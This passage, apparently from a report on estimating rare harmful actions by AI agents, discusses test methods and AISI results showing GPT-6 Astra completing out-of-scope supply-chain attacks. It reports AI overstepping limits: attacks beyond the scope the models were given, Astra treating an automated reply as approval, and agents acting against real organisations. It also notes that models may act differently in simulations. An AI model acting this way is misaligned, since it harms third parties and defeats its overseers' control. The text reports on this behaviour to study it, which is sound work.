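Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for excessively long and repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. They found severe cases in every model, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities differed greatly between models, and also between prompt distributions for the same model. They therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The test measures wasted computation, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would work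 for harmful actions by agents.

RareTrap would also be hard to apply to some of those actions. The method can approach a target response length in steps because length increases gradually, but a double payment has no intermediate levels. The shop would have to find a graded warning sign, such as the number of times the agent retries a payment, and the method would work well only if that sign usually came before the double payment.

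### Measured rates for GPT-6 Astra

Some harmful actions occur often enough for evaluators to count them directly. In September 2026, AISI published tests of whether OpenAI's models carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on. AISI gave the models security work with a limited scope, and the attacks fell outside it. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If runs are independent, the chance of at least one completed attack in ten runs is 97 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol.

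GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests. Zero attacks in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent, close to Sol's.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. The figures therefore measure what the model tended to do in these scenarios, not what OpenAI's complete product would allow. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

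Astra often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission. A shop that relies on its agent to request approval for unusual refunds would need to make sure that an automatic reply cannot count as approval.

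According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The rate outside a simulation could be lower or higher. Some evidence suggests that such behaviour can also occur outside simulations. During one of its earlier cyber tests, AISI found agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

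Results from other settings are more favourable to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because a policy's action probabilities depend on the state, and coding tasks involve different states from security tests. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.
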